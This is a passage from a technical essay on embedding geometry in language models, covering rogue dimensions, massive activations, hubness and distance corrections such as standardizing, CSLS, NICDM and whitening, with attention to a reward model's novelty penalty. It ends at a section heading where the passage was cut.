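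XLNet's dominant coordinate varies between tokens. If it were constant at 180, it would contribute 0.986 to the mean cosine, but its measured contribution is 0.973 × 0.884, or 0.86, so for some tokens it must be much smaller relative to the other coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel also describe the variance of the rogue dimensions in the last layers of XLNet and GPT-2 as exceptionally high.

A coordinate with a large mean can dominate cosine even when it has a small share of the total variance, whereas its influence on Euclidean distance depends only on that share. When a coordinate's mean is far from zero, the dot product multiplies small deviations by that mean. Coordinates centered on zero contribute products of two small deviations, which largely cancel. For example, suppose an embedding has one coordinate with mean 28 and standard deviation 3, and 767 with mean 0 and standard deviation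 1, all independent and Gaussian. The first coordinate supplies about 1 percent of the average squared distance but about 78 percent of the variation in cosine. The r² between values computed with and without it is about 0.17 for cosine and 0.90 for squared Euclidean distance.

BERT's last layer shows the same contrast. Removing the coordinate that contributed most to cosine left an r² of 0.213, whereas removing the one with the highest variance left an r² of 0.990 for Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance was less robust in GPT-2's last layer, where removing three coordinates left an r² of 0.333. Timkey and van Schijndel report an even stronger effect for XLNet, but their Euclidean results for XLNet and RoBERTa match the cosine results to three decimals in every layer. The match is probably another copying error, which leaves only the GPT-2 and BERT results as numerical evidence about Euclidean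 distance.

### The gain from standardizing

Standardizing subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This deals with both causes, because every coordinate then has mean 0 and contributes 1/768 of the average squared distance.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether standardizing makes similarity more meaningful by comparing cosines with human ratings of how similar two words are. They used four datasets with a total of 4,577 distinct word pairs, and averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardizing improved the correlation with human ratings in every layer of every model except BERT's early layers, and it worked best of the corrections they tried.

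Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions kept their high variance. Replacing each value with its rank within the embedding, so that 180 becomes the highest rank, improved every layer, though often by less than standardizing. Another method subtracts the mean, then removes the directions of greatest variance, in this case the top seven. This generally worked well but failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

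After standardizing, the last layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle layers did, or better. They had seemed to represent word meaning poorly before correction because the rogue dimensions dominated cosine similarity, even though the information was present. The test used averaged vectors for single words, so it is only indirect evidence about judging whether a whole response is familiar. Unlike whitening, standardizing also does not remove correlations between coordinates.

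### Massive activations and principal components

Rogue dimensions are easy to confuse with massive activations. A rogue dimension is defined by its behavior over a whole set of embeddings, while a massive activation is a single extreme value at a particular token. By a common criterion, a value is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same token's hidden state.

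A few extreme values can make a coordinate dominate the variance, depending on which tokens are in the set. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at one token in every 500 and 0 elsewhere. Its variance over all tokens is about 2,000, more than the combined variance of hundreds of coordinates with variance 1. If the set leaves out the extreme tokens, its variance is 0.

Principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ordered by variance. A coordinate with very high variance will nearly coincide with the leading component, but a large constant coordinate has no variance and won't appear among the components. A leading component can also be spread over all the coordinates. For example, if 768 independent coordinates each have variance 1 and a shared random amount with variance 0.1 is added to all of them, each coordinate then has variance 1.1. The component along which they vary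 together has variance 77.8, about 70 times as much. Standardizing here divides every coordinate by the same number, so it doesn't reduce that component's share of the total variance.

In the Qwen3-8B result, two directions held at least 98 percent of the variance in the middle layers. Massive activations could produce that pattern if the sample included the hidden states of first tokens, either individually or averaged with those of other tokens.

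### How massive activations arise and what they do

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through recent open models. In their main analysis of 24 models, 20 had massive activations by the criterion above. The largest activation in each model ranged from the low hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it, and depended more on model family than on size.

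In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the mechanism. The attention and feed-forward blocks in each transformer layer add their outputs to the token's hidden state, so a large value persists until a later block cancels it. In the Llama and Qwen models they examined, one or two early blocks add the extreme values, and one or a few blocks near the end add values of similar size and opposite sign.

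The early feed-forward block works as an amplifier. For the affected coordinates, its output is approximately

λ(s·h̃)²

where h̃ is the token's normalized hidden state, s is a fixed trigger direction and λ is a very large constant. Doubling the alignment with s quadruples the output. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

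The tokens that usually reach the trigger direction are the first token of the input and delimiters such as periods and line breaks. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same fixed linear map to it in every text and push it toward s. In seven models, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Delimiters attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

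*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar process in Qwen3-4B, which doesn't add a special start token to the input. The first token's hidden state jumped in layer 7 and then kept nearly the same direction through the middle layers whatever the text was, so it carried little information about the text.

Massive activations usually occur with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A token's attention weights must add up to 1, so an attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) must assign weight to some tokens even when none are relevant. Normalizing a hidden state with massive activations produces almost the same vector every time, because the few extreme values determine its direction. Attention heads can learn to use this vector as a default target.

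Massive activations aren't necessary for attention sinks. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in how they normalized hidden states. Adding a second normalization after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the index of attention sinks fell only slightly, from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. The altered model predicted text slightly better than the original.

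Removing massive activations is more damaging when a model has already learned to use them. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that use ordinary attention in only some layers and a substitute that requires less computation in the rest. Massive activations peaked just before the ordinary attention layers. Deleting the four largest values at the input to each of those layers reduced average accuracy on downstream tasks by 21.9 to 63.6 percent, depending on the model.

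Which coordinates dominate seems to depend on chance. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that started from different random seeds. The runs shared none of their top three coordinates, although within each run the coordinates settled early and stayed the same across unrelated texts. A list of coordinates to remove is therefore specific to one trained model. Weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the weights, limited how large the values in these coordinates grew.

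### The dispute over useful information

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the models rely on their rogue dimensions by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

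Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) seem to have found the opposite in *BERT Busters*. BERT-base has two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381. Zeroing the normalization parameters for both lowered the score on a sentence-similarity task by 44 points and raised the model's prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing two random dimensions barely changed the loss.

The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the coordinates in all 12 layers at once. Zeroing them only in the last layer did not disrupt the model. A coordinate can therefore be essential to computation in the middle of a network but nearly irrelevant at its end. BERT also learned to work without both coordinates when they were disabled before fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), scoring within 3 points of the full model on every task.

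In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated the damage and looked for its cause. The magnitude of BERT's two coordinates correlated with the token's frequency in the training data, particularly in the middle layers for one and the early layers for the other. Zeroing both removed the model's tendency to attend to special tokens and punctuation, and made it predict common words more often.

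Newer models show the reverse effect. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and recorded the last-layer state at the final token, which the model uses to predict the next token. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size across passages was among the top 1 percent of all values in the layer. Each model had 4 to 38 such coordinates, out of 3,584 to 5,120.

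Zeroing the outlier coordinates in the last layer reduced the accuracy of next-token prediction from 49.9 to 32.2 percent in Qwen2.5-14B and from 43.0 to 34.3 percent in Pythia-12B, but hardly affected it in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. All but one model also predicted a wider range of tokens without their outliers. When only the outliers remained, most models predicted mainly a few common tokens such as "the" and "in".

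In the five models with the clearest pattern, the outliers act much like a constant that raises the scores of common words in nearly every context. The other coordinates outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. Timkey and van Schijndel got a different result for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, but they zeroed one coordinate at a time instead of the whole group, and those models are older and much smaller.

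A nearly constant component can be important to a network but carry little information about the text. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) gives an example involving a direction instead of a single coordinate. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2, the average hidden state keeps most feed-forward units switched off by default. Removing each hidden state's component along that average in layer 10 made about nine times as many units fire strongly. The model relies on this component because it stays about the same from text to text, which also makes its size a poor guide to how two texts differ.

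Some rogue dimensions carry information about the text. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) found that outlier dimensions from pretraining persist after fine-tuning, and that a single outlier dimension can be enough to perform a task with few errors.

Much of the dispute therefore comes from confusing whether the network needs a coordinate with whether differences in that coordinate correspond to relevant differences between texts. Zeroing the coordinate tests the first, but distance scores depend on the second. Subtracting the coordinate's mean, which preserves its variation, would separate the two questions better than zeroing it.

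### The last-token embedding of a reward model

None of these studies measured rogue dimensions or massive activations in the embedding that a reward model usually uses, the last token's hidden state after the final normalization. Evidence from language models suggests that massive activations rarely appear in this embedding, but ordinary rogue dimensions probably do.

Massive activations mostly occur at the first token, and late blocks usually cancel them. Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layer of their eight models. Massive activations are more likely to affect embeddings that average over all tokens or come from an earlier layer. Chen and colleagues report a peak of 17,664 for Qwen3-8B. At the first token, a value that large adds about 35 to the average over a 500-token response. In Llama 3 8B, the last block does the canceling, so a hidden state from one layer earlier could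 still contain the extreme values.

There are three reasons for caution. First, the last token of a reward model's input is often a special end marker, and delimiters can have massive activations. Second, activations in Gemma and Qwen3.5 models tend to grow gradually and often peak in late layers, unlike in Llama models. Third, reward models are trained further, and Chen and colleagues found that instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 mainly changed the peaks in late layers.

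The final normalization doesn't stop a few coordinates from dominating similarity. The common version divides a hidden state by its length and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so with 4,096 coordinates no value can exceed 64 before the learned scaling that follows. But this step scales every coordinate by the same factor, so a coordinate with 99 percent of the squared length before it still has 99 percent after it. The learned scaling can then increase or reduce that share. The largest value that Chen and colleagues recorded anywhere in Qwen3.5-0.8B, 122, came after the final normalization.

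The outliers that Macocco and colleagues describe are closer to what a reward model would inherit, because they occur at the final token of the last layer. A reward model replaces the part of the network that turns hidden states into word predictions with a single weight vector w, so the outliers' constant boost to common words no longer has a function. But preference training gives little reason for the boost to disappear, because constant offsets cancel in comparisons. If the outliers remain nearly constant, they will compress cosine distances but not Euclidean distances. The published results give the typical size of these coordinates but not their share of the variance, so their effect on Euclidean distance is uncertain even for the original language models.

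If such a coordinate varies in a reward model, it could be useful, as in the fine-tuned models that Rudman and colleagues studied. If its weight in w is large, it could dominate both the distance and the reward, and an error in that weight would matter most for responses with unusual values in the coordinate. Standardizing would reduce the coordinate's influence on the penalty, even though distance along it might be a good warning that the reward is unreliable.

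## Hubness: points that are near neighbors of too many others

Hubness can occur even when embeddings have their mean at the origin and equal variance in every direction, so correcting anisotropy and rogue dimensions doesn't necessarily remove it. It mainly affects the distance from a response to its k-th nearest neighbor in the reference set, making that distance small for some odd responses and large for some ordinary ones.

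### Counting neighbor lists

Suppose we list the k nearest neighbors of each of m points. The k-occurrence of a point x, written Nₖ(x), is the number of lists that contain x. The lists have mk places in total, so the average k-occurrence is k, and when a hub appears in more than k lists, other points must appear in fewer. An antihub is a point with Nₖ = 0.

The usual measure of hubness is the skewness of the k-occurrences:

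skewness = average of ((Nₖ(x) − k) / σ)³

where σ is the standard deviation of Nₖ. Skewness is 0 if the distribution is symmetric and large if a few points have very high counts. The Robin Hood index is

H = Σₓ |Nₖ(x) − k| / (2k(m − 1))

For large m, this is the share of places that would have to move from popular to unpopular points for every point to appear k times.

For example, put one point at the origin and four at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The outer points are 1 away from the center and at least 1.41 from each other, so with k = 1 the center is the nearest neighbor of all four. The center's nearest neighbor is one of the outer points, and the other three are antihubs. The skewness is 1.29 and the Robin Hood index is 0.75.

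Skewness cubes each deviation from the mean, so a few extreme hubs can determine its value. The Robin Hood index gives those hubs less weight. Skewness also depends on k and the number of points, so values from studies with different settings aren't directly comparable.

### How hubs form

*Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) gives the standard explanation, which starts from the concentration of distances. If d independent coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, a point's distance from the center averages about √d. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation of that distance stays near 0.7 however large d is, so the distances become almost equal relative to their size. With 768 Gaussian coordinates, nearly all points lie between 26 and 30 from the center.

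The small differences that remain still matter for neighbor lists. The squared distance between a candidate x and a point y is

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y

The term ‖y‖² is the same for all candidates for y's list, so a candidate x can get onto the list by having a large dot product with y or a small ‖x‖², which means lying near the center. The dot product changes from one y to the next, but a small ‖x‖² helps x get onto every list. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation is √(2d) for ‖x‖² and about 2√d for 2x·y. Both grow in proportion to √d, so lying near the center remains an advantage as d increases.

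The effect on the lists is large because only the most extreme distances count. Take 10,000 Gaussian points in a very high dimension, with k = 10. A point at the usual distance from the center is on about 0.8 lists. A point two standard deviations closer to the center is on about 90, and one two standard deviations farther out is on almost none. (*On the Behavior of Intrinsically High-Dimensional Spaces* (2018) derives a closed form for k-occurrences in finite high-dimensional spaces.)

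In three dimensions, the same 10,000 points are so crowded that each point y's list of nearest neighbors contains only points right beside it, so a central point appears only on the lists of other central points. Radovanović and colleagues found that, for Gaussian data, the rank correlation between a point's 5-occurrence and its distance from the mean was −0.05 in 3 dimensions and −0.88 in 20.

They also proved that the advantage of central points grows with dimension. By their formula, a point two standard deviations nearer the center than average is, on average, 0.59 closer to the other points in 3 dimensions and 0.96 closer in 100, while the spread of those distances hardly changes.

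Real data have clusters and correlated coordinates. Across 50 datasets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data without losing information. Hubs tended to lie near the centers of clusters rather than near the overall mean. When Radovanović and colleagues shuffled the values within each coordinate, which destroys the correlations and raises the intrinsic dimension, skewness rose in most of the high-dimensional datasets. Whitening also removes correlations, so it might increase hubness too.

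### Density gradients and boundaries

*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) summarizes a rival account by Low and colleagues (2013), in which hubs come from differences in density. A point's nearest neighbors tend to lie where the data are denser, so points near density peaks appear on more nearest-neighbor lists. Boundaries have a similar effect. A point near the edge of a uniformly filled square has neighbors only on its inner side, so points farther in appear on more lists. Higher dimension matters because it puts more of the data near a boundary. In a cube with sides of length 1, the region within 0.05 of a face makes up 19 percent of the volume in 2 dimensions and more than 99.99 percent in 100.

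Points spread uniformly over a sphere can show whether high dimension is enough to produce hubness, because a sphere has no edge and the density is the same everywhere. Salvy and colleagues drew 20,000 such points in 32 dimensions and found no hubness, whereas Gaussian points in 32 dimensions had plenty, so high dimension alone is not enough. Radovanović and colleagues also cite older proofs for a torus, which has no edge either. As the dimension and the number of points grow, the distribution of the 1-occurrence on a torus approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so no large hubs appear.

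The accounts agree for a single Gaussian, whose center is also its densest point. They differ more for vectors that all have the same length. If distance from the center were the only cause of hubness, scaling real embeddings to equal length should nearly eliminate it. In the image and audio embeddings that Salvy and colleagues tested, this scaling reduced the average share of antihubs only from 20 to 12 percent. This favors the density account, though not decisively, because embeddings of equal length can still cluster around a direction, which then acts as a center.

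### Simulated data and sentence embeddings

In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) drew 10,000 points from a standard Gaussian in 3, 20 and 768 dimensions and counted how often each point was among the 10 nearest neighbors of other points (its 10-occurrence), before and after length normalization.

| Dimensions | Skewness, original | Skewness, normalized | Robin Hood index, original | Robin Hood index, normalized |
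|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 2.32 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 768 | 11.62 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.12 |

Normalization works here because it turns a centered Gaussian with equal variances into a uniform distribution on a sphere. When Nielsen and Hansen moved the mean away from the origin, normalization left the k-occurrences skewed unless the mean was subtracted first. When the mean is off-center, the normalized points lie on one small cap of the sphere, and that cap has a center.

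They then tested Sentence-BERT, a method for fine-tuning BERT-like models to produce embeddings of whole sentences. For four widely used pretrained models, skewness was between 6.6 and 11.5 on a collection of newsgroup posts, but only about 2 on news stories and on questions from Yahoo Answers. To reduce hubness they combined two methods. The first, f-norm, replaces the values in each coordinate with values from a standard Gaussian in the same order, then gives each embedding length 1. The other, mutual proximity, converts distances into probabilities that two points are each other's neighbors. They measured how often a nearest-neighbor classifier assigned a post to the wrong newsgroup. The results for one model are typical:

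| Correction | Classification error | Skewness | Robin Hood index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.58 | 0.37 |
| f-norm | 31.6% | 2.15 | 0.34 |
| Mutual proximity | 29.2% | 13.06 | 0.28 |
| Both | 28.9% | 1.89 | 0.30 |

f-norm removed most of the skewness but hardly any errors, while mutual proximity raised the skewness and removed most of the errors that the combination did. Blank posts account for much of this mismatch. Of 268 posts that were empty or contained only spaces, 252 were antihubs and 10 were on more than 100 lists each. The neighbor lists also had ten places. Probably the blank posts had identical embeddings, and the search kept returning the same ten of them. f-norm breaks such ties because it gives every post a different rank.

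The high skewness on newsgroup posts may therefore come from duplicates more than from the geometry of the embeddings. Preference data can contain many near-identical refusals, so it makes sense to remove duplicates before measuring hubness.

Nielsen and Hansen recommend checking for hubness whenever a method relies on neighbors, and correcting it if skewness exceeds 3. In their experiments, f-norm with mutual proximity always reduced errors when skewness was above 3.

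### Nuisance hubs and meaningful hubs

Some hubs are near neighbors of many points for a good reason. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, examined five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They measured the distance between a passage and a possible next token as 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A passage's ten nearest neighbors are therefore its ten most probable next tokens.

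The models processed 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections. Skewness exceeded 40 in every case, and every model had at least one token on more than 10,000 lists. But the distances didn't concentrate. Nielsen and colleagues proved that they can't unless the predictions approach equal probabilities for all tokens. The hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which really are likely continuations of many passages. In one test, the Pythia model's top prediction was correct 39 percent of the time when it was a hub and 28 percent when it wasn't.

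These hubs also changed with the type of text. When Pythia made predictions on passages from one collection, the k-occurrence of hubs had a rank correlation of 0.71 with token frequency in that collection, but 0.25 with token frequency in a collection of books. Correcting such hubs would remove useful information.

Nuisance hubs, by contrast, are neighbors of many points only because of the geometry. Nielsen and colleagues report that they generally appear when researchers compare a language model's internal vectors with one another, including the hidden states of last tokens. None of the hubness studies discussed here measured a reward model's embeddings, so this is the closest evidence to that case. In some of these comparisons, hubs appeared even though the distances didn't concentrate, which is easier to explain by density gradients than by distance concentration.

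The final normalization in a transformer makes the lengths of hidden states nearly equal before the learned scaling, but this probably isn't enough to prevent hubness, because the directions of the hidden states are far from uniform. Developers could check a particular reward model for hubs by computing k-occurrences within the reference set and reading the texts with the highest counts. A hub that is a typical answer to a common kind of question is probably meaningful, but one that has nothing in common with its neighbors is a nuisance hub.

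### Hubness and anisotropy in cross-lingual retrieval

*Hubness, Not Anisotropy, Drives Cross-Lingual Retrieval Asymmetry in Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) compares how hubness and anisotropy affect searches across languages. Even when an English proverb's nearest neighbor in Hindi is its translation, the translation's nearest neighbor in English is often a different phrase. The experiments used 6,518 idioms and proverbs in English, Bangla, Hindi and Arabic, embedded by five commercial-grade models. In a regression on how often neighbor relations were mutual, hubness explained about 30 percent of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained, and anisotropy explained 0.3 percent.

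The regression is less informative than it appears from these numbers. Hubness and one-sided neighbor relations are nearly the same thing, so a predictor that counts hubs will almost inevitably do well. If a hub appears on 100 other points' neighbor lists but its own list has only k = 10 places, at least 90 of those relations must be one-sided.

In the comparison of remedies, correcting the similarities with cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS, explained below) closed 63.5 percent of the gap between the worst and best cases. Its average effect was 130 times that of deleting the hubs. Deletion has so little effect because the next most central points take the hubs' place, as Salvy and colleagues note for Gaussian data.

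Anisotropy can still distort comparisons that depend on the size of similarities and not just their order. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting anisotropy alongside any measure of how much languages share representations.

### Effects on the k-th-neighbor score

A larger version of the earlier cross shows how a hub can make an odd response look familiar. Put one reference embedding at the origin of a 100-dimensional space and 200 others at distance 10 from it, one in each direction along each axis. The central embedding is the nearest neighbor of all 200. Now score two new responses by the distance to their nearest reference embedding (k = 1):

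- An ordinary response has the usual length of 10, with all its coordinates equal to 1. Its nearest neighbor is the hub, so its score is 10.
- An odd response points in the same direction but has length 6, which no reference embedding has. Its nearest neighbor is also the hub, and its score is 6.

The odd response looks more familiar than both the ordinary response and the 200 outer reference embeddings, which are each at distance 10 from their nearest neighbor. Penalizing unfamiliarity with the score r − λu therefore gives the odd response a 4λ advantage over the ordinary one because it is in an empty region.

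Deleting the hub changes the scores to 11.1 for the odd response and 13.4 for the ordinary one, but their order stays the same. Using the distance to the mean doesn't help either, because the odd response is also closer to the mean.

Salvy and colleagues found the same failure in the evaluation of image generators. Common metrics count a generated image as realistic if its embedding is close enough to a real image's, with the threshold set by the distances between real images' embeddings. In a simulation, they drew real and generated points from spheres with different proportions of points at each radius, and no generated point coincided with the real data. All the metrics should have been 0, but in high dimensions none of the standard metrics were 0.

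This happens because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Two real points at distance R from the center are about √2·R apart, while a generated point at a smaller distance s from the center is about √(R² + s²) from the real ones. If s is half of R, the generated point is about 21 percent closer to the real points than they are to each other.

Conversely, a normal response can look novel because it lies somewhat farther from the center than usual, which puts it farther from everything else. Radovanović and colleagues found that points with low k-occurrence tend to have high k-th-neighbor distances, and they call the antihubs produced by high dimension "artificial" outliers. When they drew 10,000 points uniformly from a cube, where no point is a genuine outlier, the gap between the highest and lowest distance to the fifth-nearest neighbor still widened as the dimension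 rose.

This contradicts the common view that concentration makes every point look equally novel. The widening gap matters for a penalty because only differences in u can change a ranking.

### Correcting the distances

Most corrections make neighbor relations more symmetric by counting two points as close only if the distance between them is small relative to each point's distances to other points. In *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (2012), Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues compare several ways of doing this.

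Local scaling divides by the distances σₓ and σᵧ from each point to its own k-th neighbor:

LS(x, y) = 1 − exp(−‖x − y‖² / (σₓσᵧ))

A close variant, the non-iterative contextual dissimilarity measure (NICDM), uses the average distances μₓ and μᵧ to the k nearest neighbors:

NICDM(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ / √(μₓμᵧ)

A hub in a dense region has a small μ, so this division increases its distances to other points. The iterative version, ICDM, repeats the step until all points have nearly the same average distance to their neighbors.

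Mutual proximity uses the whole dataset. It is the share of the n points that are farther from both x and y than x and y are from each other:

MP(x, y) = (number of points j with ‖x − j‖ > ‖x − y‖ and ‖y − j‖ > ‖x − y‖) / n

High values mean that x and y are close, so 1 − MP serves as the distance.

CSLS applies the same idea to cosine similarity:

CSLS(x, y) = 2cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the average cosine between x and its k nearest neighbors in the set being searched, and r(y) is the average cosine between y and its k nearest neighbors in the set the queries come from. A hub has a high average, so CSLS lowers its score more. *MINER* (2026) describes a system for finding images of rare objects. The system uses CSLS because the method's only setting is k, and changing k has little effect on performance.

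Schnitzer and colleagues tested mutual proximity and NICDM on 30 datasets. Average skewness (with k = 5) fell from 2.5 to 0.29 with mutual proximity and to 0.94 with NICDM. On the 13 datasets with skewness above 1.4, the accuracy of nearest-neighbor classification improved significantly in 34 of 52 comparisons, compared with 3 of 68 on the other datasets. It never fell significantly.

Salvy and colleagues obtained a different ranking on newer embeddings of images and audio. They measured hubness by the share of antihubs and by the average 5-occurrence of the top 1 percent of points, divided by 5. Without hubness, they would expect the first to be below 1 percent and the second to be slightly above 2.

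| Correction | Antihubs | Top 1% of points, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8.8 |
| Length normalization | 12% | 6.0 |
| Mutual proximity (Gaussian version) | 8% | 4.5 |
| Local scaling | 5% | 4.1 |
| CSLS | 4% | 3.2 |
| NICDM | 3% | 3.1 |
| ICDM | 0% | 1.7 |

The two studies used different data, measures and versions of mutual proximity, so they don't show which method is best. Their findings on iteration also differ. Schnitzer and colleagues dismissed it as a very minor improvement for the extra computation, but the iterative method ICDM gave the best result in all 17 combinations of dataset and embedding that Salvy and colleagues tested.

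### Scoring a new response

Most of these corrections require little computation at scoring time. If the reference set consists of both responses from 273,000 preference pairs, it holds 546,000 embeddings with 4,096 coordinates each. Comparing a new embedding with all of them takes about 2.2 billion multiplications, which the uncorrected k-th-neighbor score also requires. An 8-billion-parameter reward model uses more than a thousand times as many multiplications to read 500 tokens.

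Local scaling, NICDM and CSLS also need one stored number per reference embedding. These numbers need to be computed only once, from all pairwise distances, which takes about as much arithmetic as scoring 300 responses with the model.

Exact mutual proximity is much more demanding because it uses each reference embedding's distances to all the others. Storing these roughly 300 billion distances would take more than a terabyte. Schnitzer and colleagues propose an approximation that treats each point's distances as Gaussian and estimates their mean and standard deviation from a random sample. They report stable results with samples of only 30 points. With a fixed sample size, computation grows in proportion to the size of the reference set instead of its square.

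More seriously, these methods are designed to rank the neighbors of one point, but a penalty has to compare the distances of different responses. NICDM divides by μ_q, the new response's average distance to its own neighbors. Since μ_q also measures novelty, dividing by it cancels some of the signal.

NICDM can still correct the scores of ordinary responses that look novel only because they lie in sparse regions. Suppose reference embeddings are typically at distance 1 from their neighbors in a tight cluster and 5 in a loose one. A new response at distance 5 from its neighbors is ordinary beside the loose cluster but unusual beside the tight one. The uncorrected scores are equal, but NICDM gives about 1 beside the loose cluster and 2.2 beside the tight one.

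False familiarity near the center is harder to correct. In the 100-dimensional example, NICDM changes the scores from 6 and 10 to 0.77 and 1, so the odd response still looks more familiar. Applying ICDM's rule to new responses too would give both responses the same average distance to their neighbors and erase the difference.

Salvy and colleagues designed GICDM, a version of ICDM for generated data, to deal with this problem. It computes the correction factors from the real data alone, then derives a factor for each generated point from its distances to real points. If that factor differs too much from those of the point's real neighbors, GICDM rejects the point. A point can fail because it is too close to the real data or too far from it. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the same difference among real points. Because a misplaced point can have normal distances by coincidence, GICDM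 repeats the test with a neighborhood ten times as large.

On a benchmark of 30 checks for evaluation metrics, the best realism metric passed 18 without GICDM and 23 with it. On one set of generated images, the metric's correlation with human error rates in telling real images from generated ones rose from 0.82 to 0.95. To use GICDM in a reward penalty, developers would have to turn its accept-or-reject decision into a graded u and allow for false alarms, since each of its two tests by construction rejects about 5 percent of points that resemble the reference data.

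## Centering, standardizing and whitening embeddings

Researchers apply four linear corrections to embeddings before measuring distances: centering, standardizing, removing the top principal components, and whitening. All four change cosine similarities, and all but centering change Euclidean distances. Mahalanobis distance changes only when components are removed, because it already adjusts for the mean and covariance of the reference set.

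A small example shows how much the choice of correction matters. Take a reference set with four independent coordinates, mean μ = (100, 0, 0, 0) and standard deviations 10, 1, 1 and 0.01. The first coordinate is a rogue dimension, and the fourth hardly varies. Three new responses each differ from the mean in one coordinate:

- A = (120, 0, 0, 0)
- B = (100, 6, 0, 0)
- C = (100, 0, 0, 0.1)

### Four corrections

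Centering subtracts the reference mean from every embedding:

h′ = h − μ

Centering removes a nonzero mean. Before centering, every pair among A, B and C has a cosine of at least 0.998. Afterward, the three vectors are (20, 0, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.1), and every pair has a cosine of 0. Cosine ignores length, so C's tiny displacement now counts as much as A's. Cosine distance to the mean is now undefined, because the mean is the zero vector, which has no direction.

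Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

h′ⱼ = (hⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Standardizing stops rogue dimensions from dominating, which is why it worked best in Timkey and van Schijndel's word-similarity tests. In the example, it puts A, B and C at distances 2, 6 and 10 from the mean.

Standardizing leaves correlations in place, so the result depends on which coordinates the network uses. Suppose we only rotate the cloud of points, by replacing the second and fourth coordinates with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Both new coordinates have a standard deviation of about 0.71, and they are almost perfectly correlated. Standardizing now puts A, B and C at distances 2, 8.5 and 0.14, so C goes from the most unusual response to the most ordinary.

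The third correction removes the m directions of greatest variance. If v₁, …, vₘ are the corresponding eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, each of length 1, then

h′ = (h − μ) − Σⱼ (vⱼ·(h − μ)) vⱼ

where the sum runs from j = 1 to m. Unlike standardizing, this also works on a dominant direction that is spread over many coordinates. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed it for vectors that represent single words. With m = 1 it deletes the first coordinate in the example, which leaves A at distance 0, B at 6 and C at 0.1.

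*Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) gives a version of the procedure that can undo the correction. It centers the embedding but then subtracts the projection of the uncentered embedding, which leaves a constant, −vⱼ·μ, along each removed direction. In the example, all three responses would have a first coordinate of −100, and their cosines would be as close to 1 as before. Subtracting the projection of the centered embedding avoids the problem.

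Whitening divides the displacement along every eigenvector by the standard deviation in that direction. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors and L the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The two common forms are

PCA whitening: h′ = L^(−1/2) Vᵀ (h − μ)

ZCA whitening: h′ = V L^(−1/2) Vᵀ (h − μ)

PCA (principal component analysis) whitening and ZCA (zero-phase component analysis) whitening both remove unequal variances and correlations, so the reference set's covariance becomes the identity matrix. PCA whitening leaves the data in the eigenvectors' coordinates, while ZCA whitening rotates it back to the original ones. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that infinitely many whitening maps exist and that they differ only by a rotation. Of these, ZCA whitening moves the data least, measured by average squared distance.

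### Whitening and the Mahalanobis distance

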